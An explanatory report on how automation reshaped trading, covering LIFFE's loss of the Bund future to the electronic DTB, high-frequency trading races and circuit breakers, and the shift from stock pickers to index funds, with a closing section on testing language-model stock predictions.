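| October 1998 | over 99.9% |

On 5 June 1998 the traders in LIFFE's Bund pit held a minute's silence as the June contract expired. Callaway (1998), in *Futures traders silenced by German rival*, reported that about 31,000 September contracts changed hands in London that day, mostly as traders carried over positions from June, compared with more than 270,800 in Frankfurt.

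### Why the move was so sudden

The busier exchange has less of an advantage once both exchanges are busy. Pirrong estimated the price impact of trades on each exchange and compared it with the day's volume. An increase from 120,000 to 200,000 contracts a day made little difference, but a fall from 120,000 to 40,000 made trading much more expensive. Total Bund trading grew more than tenfold in the 1990s, so even an exchange with a minority of it could eventually have enough volume to keep price impact fairly low. By November 1997 the two exchanges had roughly the same price impact, and small differences in fees began to matter.

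Pirrong's figures show how small the cost differences between the exchanges were. In late 1997, DTB's wider spread cost traders about $0.50 more per contract than LIFFE's. Both exchanges were waiving their fees at the time, but at the usual rates DTB charged $0.33 less, so the floor was $0.17 cheaper overall. In January 1998, DTB abolished several membership charges and capped each user's trading fees at DM 4,500 a year. Traders who had reached the cap paid no fee on further contracts, compared with $0.66 in London, so the screen was now $0.16 cheaper for them.

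DTB gained 17 percentage points of market share that month. LIFFE waited until 27 March to cut its own fee from 42 to 25 pence. By then it had lost about 70 percent of the market. Pirrong quotes an unnamed former chairman of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, who said an incumbent has "already lost" by the time a rival reaches 45 percent.

The floor's spreads didn't widen noticeably until May, after most of the trading had gone. So the floor became a worse place to trade because traders left, not the reverse, and the remaining traders then had a reason to follow.

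### New members and remote access

Cantillon and Yin at first gave a different explanation. Their preliminary draft of *How and When Do Markets Tip?* (2007) attributed DTB's success mainly to electronic trading combined with easier access across the European Union. Trading screens could be installed anywhere, and during the 1990s regulators let more foreign firms connect to DTB's system. According to the draft, this combination brought in firms that had previously traded through brokers or had not existed.

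DTB grew mainly by recruiting firms that belonged to neither exchange. A study tracked the memberships of 578 financial groups through the decade. Firms outside both exchanges joined one of them 361 times, and 285 of those times they chose DTB. At most 86 LIFFE members added a DTB membership, and at most 11 of those later left LIFFE.

But in the 2008 version of the paper, which replaced the draft, Cantillon and Yin found that easier access had only a marginal effect. They used a statistical model of membership to estimate what would have happened if joining DTB from abroad had stayed as costly as in 1990, and the predicted number of members hardly fell. Abolishing DTB's admission fee of DM 102,000 would have had a much larger effect, giving DTB half of all memberships at least a year and a half sooner. Their revised explanation is that German banks supplied DTB's first business, and DTB then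 attracted firms that cared less about trading in a busy market or liked its other products.

The model probably understates the effect of access on trading. Cantillon and Yin acknowledge that it leaves out how each new member makes an exchange more attractive to others. It also counts memberships, so a one-person firm weighs as much as a large broker. Pirrong reports that by October 1997, ten American brokers with DTB terminals accounted for 18 percent of the exchange's Bund volume. Some of that business might have reached Frankfurt anyway, but ten firms would barely change a count of members.

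Cantillon and Yin say their paper doesn't explain why the market tipped when it did. Pirrong's account explains the timing, because the fee cut and the jump in market share came in the same month. The two accounts fit together fairly well: the banks and the new members brought enough trading to the screen to make it a real alternative, and lower costs then tipped the market.

### What the law allowed

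At first, only firms with an office in Germany could trade on DTB. French and Dutch traders gained access in September 1994. In January 1996 the EU's Investment Services Directive came into force, requiring each member state to recognise exchanges and investment firms that another had authorised. This opened London to DTB, which had lobbied the British authorities without success. In February the American futures regulator allowed traders in the United States to connect. By the autumn of 1997 a sixth of DTB's members were based in London.

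These rules only permitted foreign screens. None of them ordered a floor to close or gave electronic quotes the better legal protection that the Order Protection Rule later gave them in the United States. But they helped DTB much more than LIFFE, because a member of a floor exchange still needed someone in the pit in London. The earlier restrictions had sheltered the floor, whether or not anyone intended them to.

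### A cheaper market, but not clearly a better one

Pirrong found that the floor was better at limiting how much a trade moved the price. On days when an exchange traded between 100,000 and 200,000 contracts, the average price impact of a trade was about three and a half times larger on the screen. This is probably because traders on a screen are anonymous, which makes adverse selection worse than on a floor. Researchers suggested the same about New York.

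The exact ratio is uncertain because LIFFE's records of trade sizes were unreliable and Pirrong had to infer the sizes from prices. But spreads support the same conclusion. Even after DTB had the whole market, its spreads were slightly wider than LIFFE's had been in early 1997. Customers accepted slightly lower quality in return for lower fees and fewer staff, and the exchange with the lower total cost won the market.

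### Did complex contracts need a floor?

In May 1998, LIFFE had nearly lost the Bund but still dominated futures on short-term interest rates. A spokesperson told Verity that the Bund was a simple contract that suited a screen, but that no existing electronic platform could replicate how the pit handled the more complex short-term rate futures. Traders often buy and sell several of these together, such as contracts that expire in different months.

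LIFFE had used a screen for after-hours trading since 1989, and now built a better one, LIFFE CONNECT. British government bond futures moved there in April 1999. LIFFE reported that their average daily volume in May was 41 percent higher than in March, their last full month on the floor. The short-term interest rate contracts followed between 23 August and 20 September, under a timetable that LIFFE (1999) had published in the spring. For a while, customers could choose between the floor and the screen.

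Most of them stayed on the floor at first. The largest contract was the Euribor future, based on the rate at which banks lend each other euros for three months. LIFFE reported that the screen's share of it averaged 22 percent in the first week and later passed 30 percent. FX Markets' *Most STIRs To Stay On Outcry Floor At Liffe* described the exchange as entering a "perilous phase". On 25 October LIFFE (1999) announced that floor trading in all these futures would end on 19 November. It had planned a transition of several months, but said that customers wanted a faster one. These contracts left the floor about eighteen months after the spokesperson claimed they needed a pit.

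LIFFE moved its options to the screen in May 2000. By then it was advertising its system as the only one that could handle the complexity of short-term interest rate products. The last three of its 26 pits closed that November.

The spokesperson may have been right about the platforms available in 1998, but the obstacle was a missing feature, which LIFFE's programmers added. The episode is weaker evidence of what customers preferred, because the board closed the pit while many of them were still using it. The Independent reported that some banks thought the floor suited these contracts best, and that floor traders complained that nobody had consulted them. By its own figures, LIFFE had over 90 percent of the market in Euribor futures that year, so unhappy customers had few other places to trade. The exchange feared losing that market as it had lost the market in Bund futures, so it automated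 before a rival could take the business.

### Chicago and the floors that remain

The Chicago exchanges, on which LIFFE had modelled its floor, also kept their pits. When Sarkar and Tozzi were writing, the Chicago Board of Trade had recently spent $180 million on new pits. But volume on its after-hours electronic system grew by 143 percent in 1997, while its total volume grew by 9 percent. Floor traders had reason to resist such systems, so the exchange gave its full members 70 percent of the profits from this one.

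Eurex tried to repeat its success by offering futures on American government bonds in the United States. This time the established exchange cut its fees before Eurex opened, and Eurex had no group of loyal banks to bring it business. Pirrong reports that Eurex won only a trivial share of the market in its first months.

Chicago's pits instead lost their trade to their own exchanges' electronic trading systems. CME Group, which owns both of the big Chicago futures exchanges, closed most of its futures pits in July 2015, when open outcry accounted for about 1 percent of its futures volume.

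Options pits lasted longer. A single order can combine several options with different prices and expiry dates, and so many combinations are possible that most have no standing quote. A broker in a pit can ask a group of traders for a price on the whole package. When CME Group decided in 2021 not to reopen most of the pits it had shut during the pandemic, it kept the one for options on short-term dollar interest rates. Cboe, a Chicago options exchange, opened a new floor in 2022. It argues, much as LIFFE did in 1998, that people are better at handling large and complicated orders.

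In 2021, the London Metal Exchange proposed permanently closing its trading floor, the Ring. Many firms that buy and sell physical metal objected because their supply contracts refer to the official prices set there. The exchange therefore reopened the Ring that September to set those prices, but moved the calculation of its daily closing prices to the screen.

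## High-frequency trading and the cost of being slow

After exchanges replaced their trading floors with screens, trading firms began to compete on speed. A market maker can judge every piece of news correctly and still lose money if its rivals act first.

### How a slow market maker loses money

Suppose a stock is worth $10.00 and a market maker offers to sell 1,000 shares at $10.01. News then raises the value to $10.05. The market maker understands the news as well as anyone and starts to cancel its offer, but a faster trader buys the shares first. The market maker has sold shares worth $10,050 for $10,010, so it loses $40. Traders call the outdated offer a "stale quote" and the faster trader's purchase "sniping".

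A human approval step guarantees this loss whenever a fast rival sees the same news. People need about a quarter of a second just to react to a signal, and by then the rival's software has bought the shares, so better judgment doesn't help. The firm could let its software cancel quotes freely and require approval only for new ones. That would avoid the $40 loss, but after each piece of news the firm would have no quotes in the market until a person approved new ones, while its rivals were already trading.

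A slow firm can break even despite its losses on stale quotes. An ordinary sale at $10.01, when the stock is worth $10.00, earns it $10. If it makes four such sales for every piece of news, it earns $40 from them and loses $40 on its stale quote. If the market maker is instead one of four equally fast firms, it cancels in time in a quarter of cases, so its average loss is $30 and it keeps $10. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) show that this can be a stable outcome in theory. Slow and fast firms quote the same prices, but the slow ones lose every race and make no profit. If a slow firm had to pay someone to approve its prices, it would lose money.

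### From seconds to microseconds

The average New York Stock Exchange trade took 14 seconds in 2005. By 2008, according to the SEC Historical Society, high-frequency traders were completing trades in three to seven milliseconds. In 2010 the exchange opened a data centre in New Jersey where brokers could pay to keep their computers within feet of the one that matched orders, which saved a few more milliseconds.

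Firms now measure their speed in millionths of a second (microseconds), and sometimes in billionths. Aquilina and colleagues found that the fastest traders in London in 2015 could respond to an update from the exchange in about 29 microseconds. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of data from the Chicago futures exchange CME, describes separate transactions only a few microseconds apart. Its leading explanation is that firms were racing each other, but CME's public data omit the failed attempts that would confirm this.

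High-frequency trading made up about half of American share trades by 2009. Estimates vary because public data don't identify these traders. The research firm Tabb Group put high-frequency trading at 61 percent of shares traded in 2009 and at 51 percent later, according to WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself*. In Europe, regulators studied 100 stocks in May 2013 and estimated its share at 24 to 43 percent of trading by value, depending on the method, as CMS's *ESMA* (2014) reports. For the United States in 2025, O'Connor (2025), in *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined*, gives about 45 percent of volume, but that figure covers all market makers that are not banks, and O'Connor works for a broker. These estimates suggest that high-frequency traders had won most of their share of the American market by 2009, and that firms have since competed mainly with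 each other.

### Measuring the races

Ordinary trading records show who won a race but not who lost it, so Aquilina and colleagues used the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had obtained from the exchange. These included failed attempts to buy shares that someone else had just bought, or to cancel a quote that a rival had already taken. The data contained about 2.2 billion messages and covered the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

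The researchers counted an event as a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel quotes in the same stock at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The second message also had to arrive too soon after the first to be a reaction to it, which on average meant within about 200 microseconds.

The average stock among the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, two that could form a race would have come within 200 microseconds of each other less than twice a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. A stock's races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume.

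Six firms won 82 percent of the races. About 90 percent of races ended with someone taking the stale quote, and the rest with someone cancelling it in time. Participants outside the top six had posted 58 percent of the quotes taken in races, by volume. Slower firms were therefore still quoting prices, as the theory allows, and much of the sniping was at their expense.

The average race was worth only about £2 to the winner, and a fifth of races lost money. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that together the races impose a cost of about 0.005 percent of the value of other trading, or about $50 on a $1 million trade. Market makers recover this cost through wider spreads. Without the races, trading immediately at the quoted prices would cost about 17 percent less.

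The researchers estimate that the total at stake is about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The global figure is much less certain than the count of races, because they extrapolated it from nine weeks of trading on one exchange.

Despite the costs of sniping, investors have gained from automation overall. Aquilina and colleagues say that trading costs clearly fell as computers replaced people, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026), Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues distinguish fast traders who post quotes from those who take them. They trained a model on Nasdaq data that identified high-frequency traders, then used it to estimate both activities in American stocks from 2010 to 2023. A typical-sized increase (one standard deviation) in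 quote-posting was associated with spreads 28 percent narrower, and the same increase in quote-taking with spreads 38 percent wider. They caution against reading these figures as precise causal effects, but the pattern fits the London evidence.

### Why firms keep paying for speed

Budish, Cramton and Shim argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that the race for speed is wasteful even though each firm has good reason to take part. Suppose four equally fast firms compete for the $40 from the stale quote. Each wins a quarter of the time and earns $10 on average. If one buys a better connection that costs $5 per race, it wins every time and makes $35. The other three then have to buy it too. Each firm again wins a quarter of the races but now earns only $5 on average. Together they spend $20 per race and no firm wins more often than before, but a firm that refused to spend would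 earn nothing.

In this model, the $40 prize exists because exchanges process orders one at a time. Even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has the same equipment, one order has to come first. Faster equipment changes who collects the $40 but doesn't eliminate it. Slides published by the New York Fed, *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, describe the sniping opportunities as roughly constant despite the spending on speed.

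Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fills them all at a single price. In the example, the stale offer to sell at $10.01 may still be there when the interval ends. But several traders now know the shares are worth $10.05, and because being first no longer helps, they have to outbid each other. Their bids raise the price to about $10.05, so the slow market maker loses almost nothing.

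This protection depends on at least two informed traders wanting the shares. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that long intervals between auctions let prices become outdated, while short ones leave some room for sniping. Batch auctions would make it less expensive to be late, but a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to review and approve a price.

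European exchanges run a version of these auctions alongside continuous trading. The auctions handled 7.9 percent of European share trading in the first quarter of 2026, up from 5.2 percent a year earlier, according to the *European Equities Q1 2026 Review* (2026) from Cboe, which runs the largest such auction. But Rosenblatt's *European Securities Volumes* (2026) shows that their share fell by about one percentage point in August. The auctions' early growth followed European limits on dark trading (trading without publicly displayed quotes), so regulation may have contributed to it.

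BETTER FINANCE (2026), a federation of individual investors' groups, objects that these auctions rely on prices from continuous markets. If too much trading moves away from those markets, the prices may become less reliable. Continuous trading against publicly displayed quotes on the European Union's main exchanges fell from about 35 percent of turnover in 2022 to 27 percent in 2025, though auctions account for only part of that decline. The auctions' reliance on continuous markets also means that Europe hasn't tested the full proposal, in which auctions would replace continuous trading.

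### An exchange that slows orders down

IEX, an American stock exchange, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. Suppose the stock in the example rises to $10.05 on other exchanges while an offer at $10.01 is waiting on IEX. The delay on a fast trader's buy order gives IEX's computers time to detect the change and reprice the offer, if the customer has chosen an order type that allows it. IEX also uses a formula called the Signal to predict when a price is about to change, as Markets Media explains.

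The delay has attracted business. IEX reports that it handled 8.6 percent of trading on American exchanges in the third quarter of 2026, up from the 5.6 percent it reported for the first half of 2025. It handles only 4.3 percent of all American stock trading, because more than half of that trading takes place off exchanges. After IEX won approval to become an exchange in June 2016, some rivals that had opposed its application planned their own delays, according to WatersTechnology's *Slowdown Showdown*. Ibikunle and colleagues found that their measures of high-frequency trading fell after one of these rivals, NYSE Amex, introduced a delay in 2017.

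So an exchange can choose to be slower and survive, at least when the delay protects its customers. IEX had some legal help. The SEC decided in 2016 that IEX's delay was short enough to count as immediate, so the Order Protection Rule covered its quotes.

We can infer little about human review from IEX's success, however, because a person's quarter-second reaction takes about 700 times as long as the delay. The design also works only because IEX's software automatically updates the waiting orders while the sniper is delayed.

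### Controls that people set in advance

People can't approve each trade at these speeds, but they can decide beforehand when the machines must stop. Two accidents show why the details of those decisions matter.

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, described the sale in a joint report that year. The algorithm's target was 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which increased the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale that combined manual trading with algorithms sensitive to price and time, the company had taken more than five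 hours to sell as many contracts.

The futures exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised and began to recover. Voluntary human review contributed to a second crisis, this one in the stock market. Many market makers had programmed their systems to stop after large price moves so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation. Some then withdrew altogether. With so few buyers left, some shares briefly traded for a cent.

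In this episode, known as the Flash Crash, the five-second pause stopped everyone in the futures market at once, so no firm lost business to a rival that kept trading. When market makers stopped trading individually, orders kept coming and there was hardly anyone to fill them. Budish and colleagues argued in a letter to the CFTC that batch auctions would make small crashes of this kind less likely because more orders would be available to trade against.

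After the crash, American regulators approved pauses for individual stocks and later added limits on how far a stock's price can move within a few minutes. They also revised the rules for stopping the whole market. A fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 now generally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends it for the day. These rules, called circuit breakers, halted the market four times in March 2020.

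A firm also needs limits on its own software. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, which it had proposed before the crash. The rule requires brokers with direct access to a market to have automatic checks that block orders above preset financial limits and orders that appear to be mistakes.

Knight Capital, a large American market maker, was subject to this rule when its trading system failed on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new software on seven of eight servers. On the eighth, customers' orders activated an old, defective program, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

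Knight had people who could have intervened. Its systems sent staff 97 emails pointing to the problem before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made the problem worse. The firm had no automatic control to stop the orders once its losses or holdings grew too large. The SEC found that Knight had violated the Market Access Rule and fined it $12 million.

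European law requires trading firms to have a kill switch that immediately cancels all their outstanding orders. A person can press it, but only preset limits can act within milliseconds. EU supervisors also check the limits that firms apply to orders before sending them. These limits should prevent erroneous orders and malfunctions that could disrupt the market, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). Adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a firm from these rules. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* states that trading still counts as algorithmic if a computer determines even one feature of an order, such as its price or timing.

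## Stock pickers, index funds and quantitative managers

Rivals who trade a few microseconds faster are little threat to fund managers who hold shares for months or years, but those managers still lost customers. Index funds held 19 percent of the money in American long-term funds at the end of 2010 and 52 percent at the end of 2025, according to the Investment Company Institute's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (2026). The institute is the fund industry's trade association, and its figures cover mutual funds and exchange-traded funds (which investors buy and sell like shares).

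### Three kinds of fund

A discretionary manager picks investments by personal judgment. For example, one might read a company's accounts, question its executives, conclude that a share trading at $50 is worth $60, and buy it.

An index fund buys all the securities in a published index, or a representative sample of them. If one company makes up 6 percent of the index, the fund puts $6 of every $100 into it, whether or not the price is sensible. The fund needs no analysts, so it is cheap to run. People still make some decisions. For example, a committee chooses the companies in the S&P 500, but that one committee serves every fund that tracks the index.

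A quantitative manager tries to beat the market with a model. The model might score 3,000 stocks on their profits, prices and recent returns, and the fund then buys those with the highest scores. People design the model and decide when to change it, but they generally don't choose individual stocks.

Statistics on "active" funds usually combine discretionary and quantitative managers, so they show how the whole group did against index funds but not whether people or models picked stocks better.

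### Sharpe's arithmetic

*The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) gives the best-known explanation of why active funds tend to lose to index funds, and it doesn't depend on how good the active managers are.

Suppose investors own $100 billion of shares, of which index funds hold $40 billion and active investors hold $60 billion. In one year the market returns 8 percent, or $8 billion. The index funds own every share in proportion to its market value, so they also earn 8 percent, or $3.2 billion. That leaves $4.8 billion for the active investors, which is 8 percent of their $60 billion. If one active investor earns 10 percent, others must earn less than 8 percent.

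If index funds charge 0.05 percent a year and active managers charge 0.70 percent, the average dollar in an index fund earns 7.95 percent after costs and the average actively managed dollar earns 7.30 percent. Better analysis wouldn't change this, because even if every active manager became twice as skilled, they would still share the same $4.8 billion.

Even a small difference in fees compounds. At 8 percent a year before fees, $100 grows in 20 years to about $462 with a fee of 0.05 percent and about $409 with a fee of 0.70 percent. The more expensive fund costs the investor $53, about a seventh of the gain. The fee gap in this example is close to the actual average between active and index funds for American stocks, which Elm Wealth (2023), an investment firm, put at roughly 0.6 percentage points.

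Sharpe's result applies to all active investors together, including individuals, pension funds and hedge funds. At the end of 2025, active American stock funds held only 11 percent of the US stock market. These funds could therefore all have beaten the market at the expense of less skilled investors without contradicting Sharpe's result.

Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, found another gap in Sharpe's argument, which assumes that the market portfolio never changes. In practice, companies issue and buy back shares, and indices add and drop companies, so even index funds have to trade. Suppose active investors buy a company's new shares at $20 and sell them to index funds at $21 when the company joins the index. The active investors gain $1 a share from the index funds, so active managers as a group can be worth paying. Pedersen is a principal at AQR Capital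 Management, which sells active funds, but his objection is logically correct. The gains may still be too small to cover active funds' fees.

### How often active funds lose

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which earns money from funds that track its indices, publishes scorecards called SPIVA that compare active funds with an index. In 2025, 79 percent of active funds that invested in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500. In the first half of 2026, 67 percent did (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, 2026). There were only three years in the past 25 when most of these funds beat the index (S&P Dow Jones Indices, *Measuring the Managers*, 2026).

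The scorecards also count funds that closed during the period. Leaving them out would make fund performance look better than it was, because funds that perform badly close more often. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* found that 23 percent of the worst-performing quarter of American stock funds merged or closed within the next five years, compared with 10 percent of the best quarter.

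Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) compares active funds with the average index fund in the same category, after fees. This is fairer than comparing them with the index itself, since nobody can invest in an index for free. The report's success rates, given below, are the share of active funds that survived the whole period and beat that average.

| Active funds investing in | 12 months to June 2026 | 10 years to June 2026 |
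|---|---|---|
| All categories studied | just over 40% | 25% |
| Large US companies | 27% | 13% |
| Mid-sized US companies | 47% | 25% |
| Small US companies | 49% | 29% |
| Foreign and global stocks | 44% | 27% |
| Real estate | 61% | 43% |
| Bonds | 52% | 45% |

The one-year figures are a poor guide to skill. The previous *US Active/Passive Barometer* (Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara, 2026) shows that 67 percent of active corporate bond funds succeeded in 2024 and 4 percent in 2025. The rate for the year to June 2026 was 34 percent. The managers' judgment can hardly have changed that much, so most of the swing must have come from market conditions that affected them all.

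Over long periods the results are worse. In the 20 years to the end of 2025, 95 percent of American stock funds trailed a broad index and fewer than half survived, according to SPIVA figures in Swedroe's *Active Management's Persistent Failure*. The average dollar in these funds lagged the index by about 1.5 percentage points a year. That gap is more than twice the fee difference in the example, so fees may not be the only reason active funds trail the index.

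### What the fees explain

In *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty added fees back to funds' returns to test whether fees explain why most funds trail their index. Over the ten years to the end of 2025, 73 percent of bond mutual funds trailed their index after fees, but only 38 percent did before fees. Fees therefore seem to explain why most bond funds trailed. Among stock funds, 87 percent trailed after fees and 71 percent before, so Ganti and colleagues conclude that fees alone can't explain why most stock funds trail.

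The 71 percent figure is consistent with Sharpe's argument. Adding back a fund's fee still leaves its return reduced by trading costs, which are also a cost of active management. Most funds can also trail the index even when the average dollar invested in them matches it. If the index returns 8 percent and three funds of equal size return 7, 7 and 10 percent, two of the three trail the index, but together they match it. The before-fee comparison covers 1,731 American stock funds and the after-fee comparison covers 2,456, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of fees.

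Even so, the typical stock picker's judgment evidently didn't add enough to returns to cover its cost. This doesn't show that a machine judged better, because an index fund makes no predictions. It relies on the prices that other investors' research and trading have produced, and it charges almost nothing. A manager could be right about most companies and still lose customers because the judgment added less than it cost. A lender can't rely on market prices in this way, since no public price shows how likely an applicant is to repay.

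### Where active managers do better

Active managers have done relatively well in bonds, real estate and the shares of smaller companies. Morningstar suggests that small companies' shares are priced less efficiently, which would leave more pricing mistakes for a careful analyst to find. In the first half of 2026, only 38 percent of emerging-market funds and 35 percent of funds for small foreign companies trailed their SPIVA benchmarks.

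These successes often fade. Swedroe reports that 94 percent of emerging-market funds trailed over 20 years. In Japan, more than seven in ten funds for large companies beat their benchmark in the first half of 2026, but a majority in every category trailed theirs over longer periods, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Japan Scorecard* (2026). In bonds, some of the advantage may come from taking more risk rather than from judgment. Morningstar notes that active bond funds tend to lend to riskier borrowers than index funds. Those borrowers pay more interest, so the active funds look better as long as few borrowers default.

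A human manager can also compete by charging less. Over the ten years to June 2026, 33 percent of active funds in the cheapest fifth succeeded, compared with 20 percent in the most expensive fifth. The average fee for stock mutual funds, weighted by assets, fell from 0.99 percent in 2000 to 0.40 percent in 2025, according to the Investment Company Institute. That average falls when a fund cuts its fee and also when investors move to a cheaper fund.

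Customers have left active managers of American stock funds, who do worse against index funds than bond managers do. The Investment Company Institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026) reports that index funds hold 64 percent of the money in American stock funds but only 38 percent in bond funds. In June, investors withdrew a net $24 billion from active American stock funds and put $65 billion into American stock index funds. Active bond funds received $36 billion, almost as much as the $40 billion for bond index funds. Active funds of all kinds still managed $18.8 trillion.

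### Why customers took decades to leave

Index mutual funds have existed since the 1970s and took about half a century to gain a majority of fund assets, whereas the trading floor for German bond futures lost its business in under two years.

One reason is that investors can hardly see the disadvantage in any single fund. Suppose a fund falls behind the index by 0.65 percentage points a year on average, and luck typically moves its result by 5 points in either direction. By the usual statistical standard, an investor would need more than 200 years of results to rule out bad luck. A trader who lost $40 on a stale quote knew at once, but the case against active funds only became clear when researchers tallied the results of thousands of them over many years.

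Another reason is that the people who recommended funds often earned commissions on them. Many American mutual funds charged a sales commission, called a load. Since 1980, the SEC has let funds pay for marketing and sales out of investors' money, through charges called 12b-1 fees. A broker who relied on these payments had little reason to recommend an index fund that didn't make them. By 2025, the vast majority of new money in long-term mutual funds went into share classes with neither a load nor a 12b-1 fee, according to the Investment Company Institute. At the end of 2012, Britain banned commissions to financial advisers on new investment sales.

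### What pension and disclosure law did

No American law required savers or pension plans to use index funds, but several rules helped funds with low fees. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 requires the people in charge of a company pension plan to act prudently, diversify its investments and pay only reasonable expenses. An index fund can easily satisfy all three duties, but so can a diversified, low-fee fund run by a stock picker.

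Since 2012, the Labor Department has required plans in which workers choose their own investments to tell them what each option costs, including the annual cost in dollars per $1,000 invested. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the people in charge of a plan must keep monitoring its investments after choosing them. Edison employees had complained that their plan offered expensive versions of mutual funds when cheaper versions were available.

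These rules give low fees an advantage, whether a person or a program picks the investments. They may have sped up the move to index funds, but they didn't start it. Investors have withdrawn money from active American stock mutual funds in every year after 2005, starting well before the disclosure rules. The index share of long-term fund assets rose by 9 percentage points between 2010 and 2015 and by 12 points in each of the next two five-year periods. This faster growth is consistent with some effect from disclosure, but falling fees and growing evidence against active funds could have produced the same pattern.

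### Quantitative managers

Unlike index funds, quantitative managers make predictions, so they are a better test of whether machines judge investments better than people. *Man vs. Machine*, a 2017 paper by Campbell Harvey, Sandy Rattray, Andrew Sinclair and Otto Van Hemert, compared human and machine management in hedge funds, which serve mainly wealthy and institutional investors. It used the funds' own descriptions to separate discretionary funds from systematic ones, which follow rules with little daily human intervention.

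From 1996 to 2014 the two groups performed about equally well after adjusting for risk, but systematic funds managed only about a quarter of hedge fund assets at the end of that period. The researchers suggested that some large investors avoided systematic funds out of a general distrust of algorithms, which the results did not justify. Most of the researchers worked for Man Group, which sells systematic funds, so they had a commercial interest in that argument, although they did not claim that systematic funds had performed better.

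Discretionary managers kept most of the business for at least two decades after systematic competitors appeared. Those competitors were not clearly better, and they charged more than index funds.

*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, a 2024 paper by Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Junbo Wang and Baozhong Yang, describes an AI analyst trained on company disclosures, industry trends and economic data. The AI predicted stock returns better than most human analysts did, and it was strongest when there was a lot of relevant public information. People did better on companies in financial distress and on those whose value lay in intangible assets, such as patents or brands, where knowledge of the particular business mattered.

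Cao and colleagues also gave the analysts' forecasts to the model as an extra input. The model set the weight given to those forecasts, and no person could overrule the result. This combination worked better than the model alone and substantially reduced extreme errors. The way they combined the two may explain why their result differs from the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two. The study therefore supports paying people for information that the model lacks, but it doesn't test whether letting them overrule the model would help.

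### Language models that pick stocks

Language models can read news and company reports, work that once required an analyst. Testing their stock picks on past data is difficult because a model may have learned the outcome in training. A model trained on text up to 2024 may recommend Nvidia shares for 2023 because that text covers their sharp rise.

The simplest safeguard is to test the model only on events after its training data ended. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang did this in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, first released in 2023. They asked the model whether each news headline was good or bad for the company's share price. Its answers helped predict the next day's returns, especially for smaller companies. Profits from trading on its answers declined as more investors adopted language models.

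Researchers who want a longer test have tried telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date, or hiding company names, but neither method is reliable. *The Memorization Problem*, a 2025 paper by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Mingyin Zhu, found that a model could recall exact past values of economic and market data despite such instructions, and could often work out which company a disguised text described.

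A more thorough solution is to train a separate model for each period, using only text that existed at the time. Songrun He and colleagues did this in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, also from 2025. Their models predicted the next day's returns from news about as well as a much larger ordinary model. Knowledge of the future may therefore distort that task only modestly, although it would help a model more in picking stocks for a whole year.

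Short tests can also mislead even when the model has seen no data from the test period. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, a 2025 paper by Weixian Waylon Li and colleagues, tested published trading strategies on more stocks and over a longer period than their inventors had. Much of the reported advantage disappeared. Developers have since released stronger models, but so little time has passed since their training ended that tests on later data must also be short.

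### Why some research must survive

Index funds cost less than active funds and usually do better, but they can't replace all active investors. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected everything that research could discover, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it. Prices would then stop reflecting new information, and anyone who did the research could make money again.

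Suppose that mistakes in share prices are worth $10 million a year to the people who find them, and that a research team costs $1 million a year. Ten teams can cover their costs, but an eleventh would make all of them lose money. If five teams close, more mistakes go uncorrected, and the other five earn $2 million each, which gives new teams a reason to start. The number of teams settles where each earns just enough to cover its costs, and prices always stay slightly wrong.

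The argument implies that index investing has a limit but doesn't establish where it is. Index funds for American stocks held 19 percent of the US stock market at the end of 2025, up from 11 percent in 2015. Investors other than these funds and their actively managed competitors held 69 percent, and some of them also follow an index. A few well-paid research teams might be enough to keep prices reasonably accurate, in which case index funds could still grow a lot.

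The same argument applies when software does the research. Suppose software can do a team's work for $100,000. Many more investors can then afford to look for pricing mistakes, and they will correct most of the ones software can find. A human team that costs $1 million could stay in business only by finding enough mistakes that the software misses. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that it should look among distressed companies and those with hard-to-measure assets.

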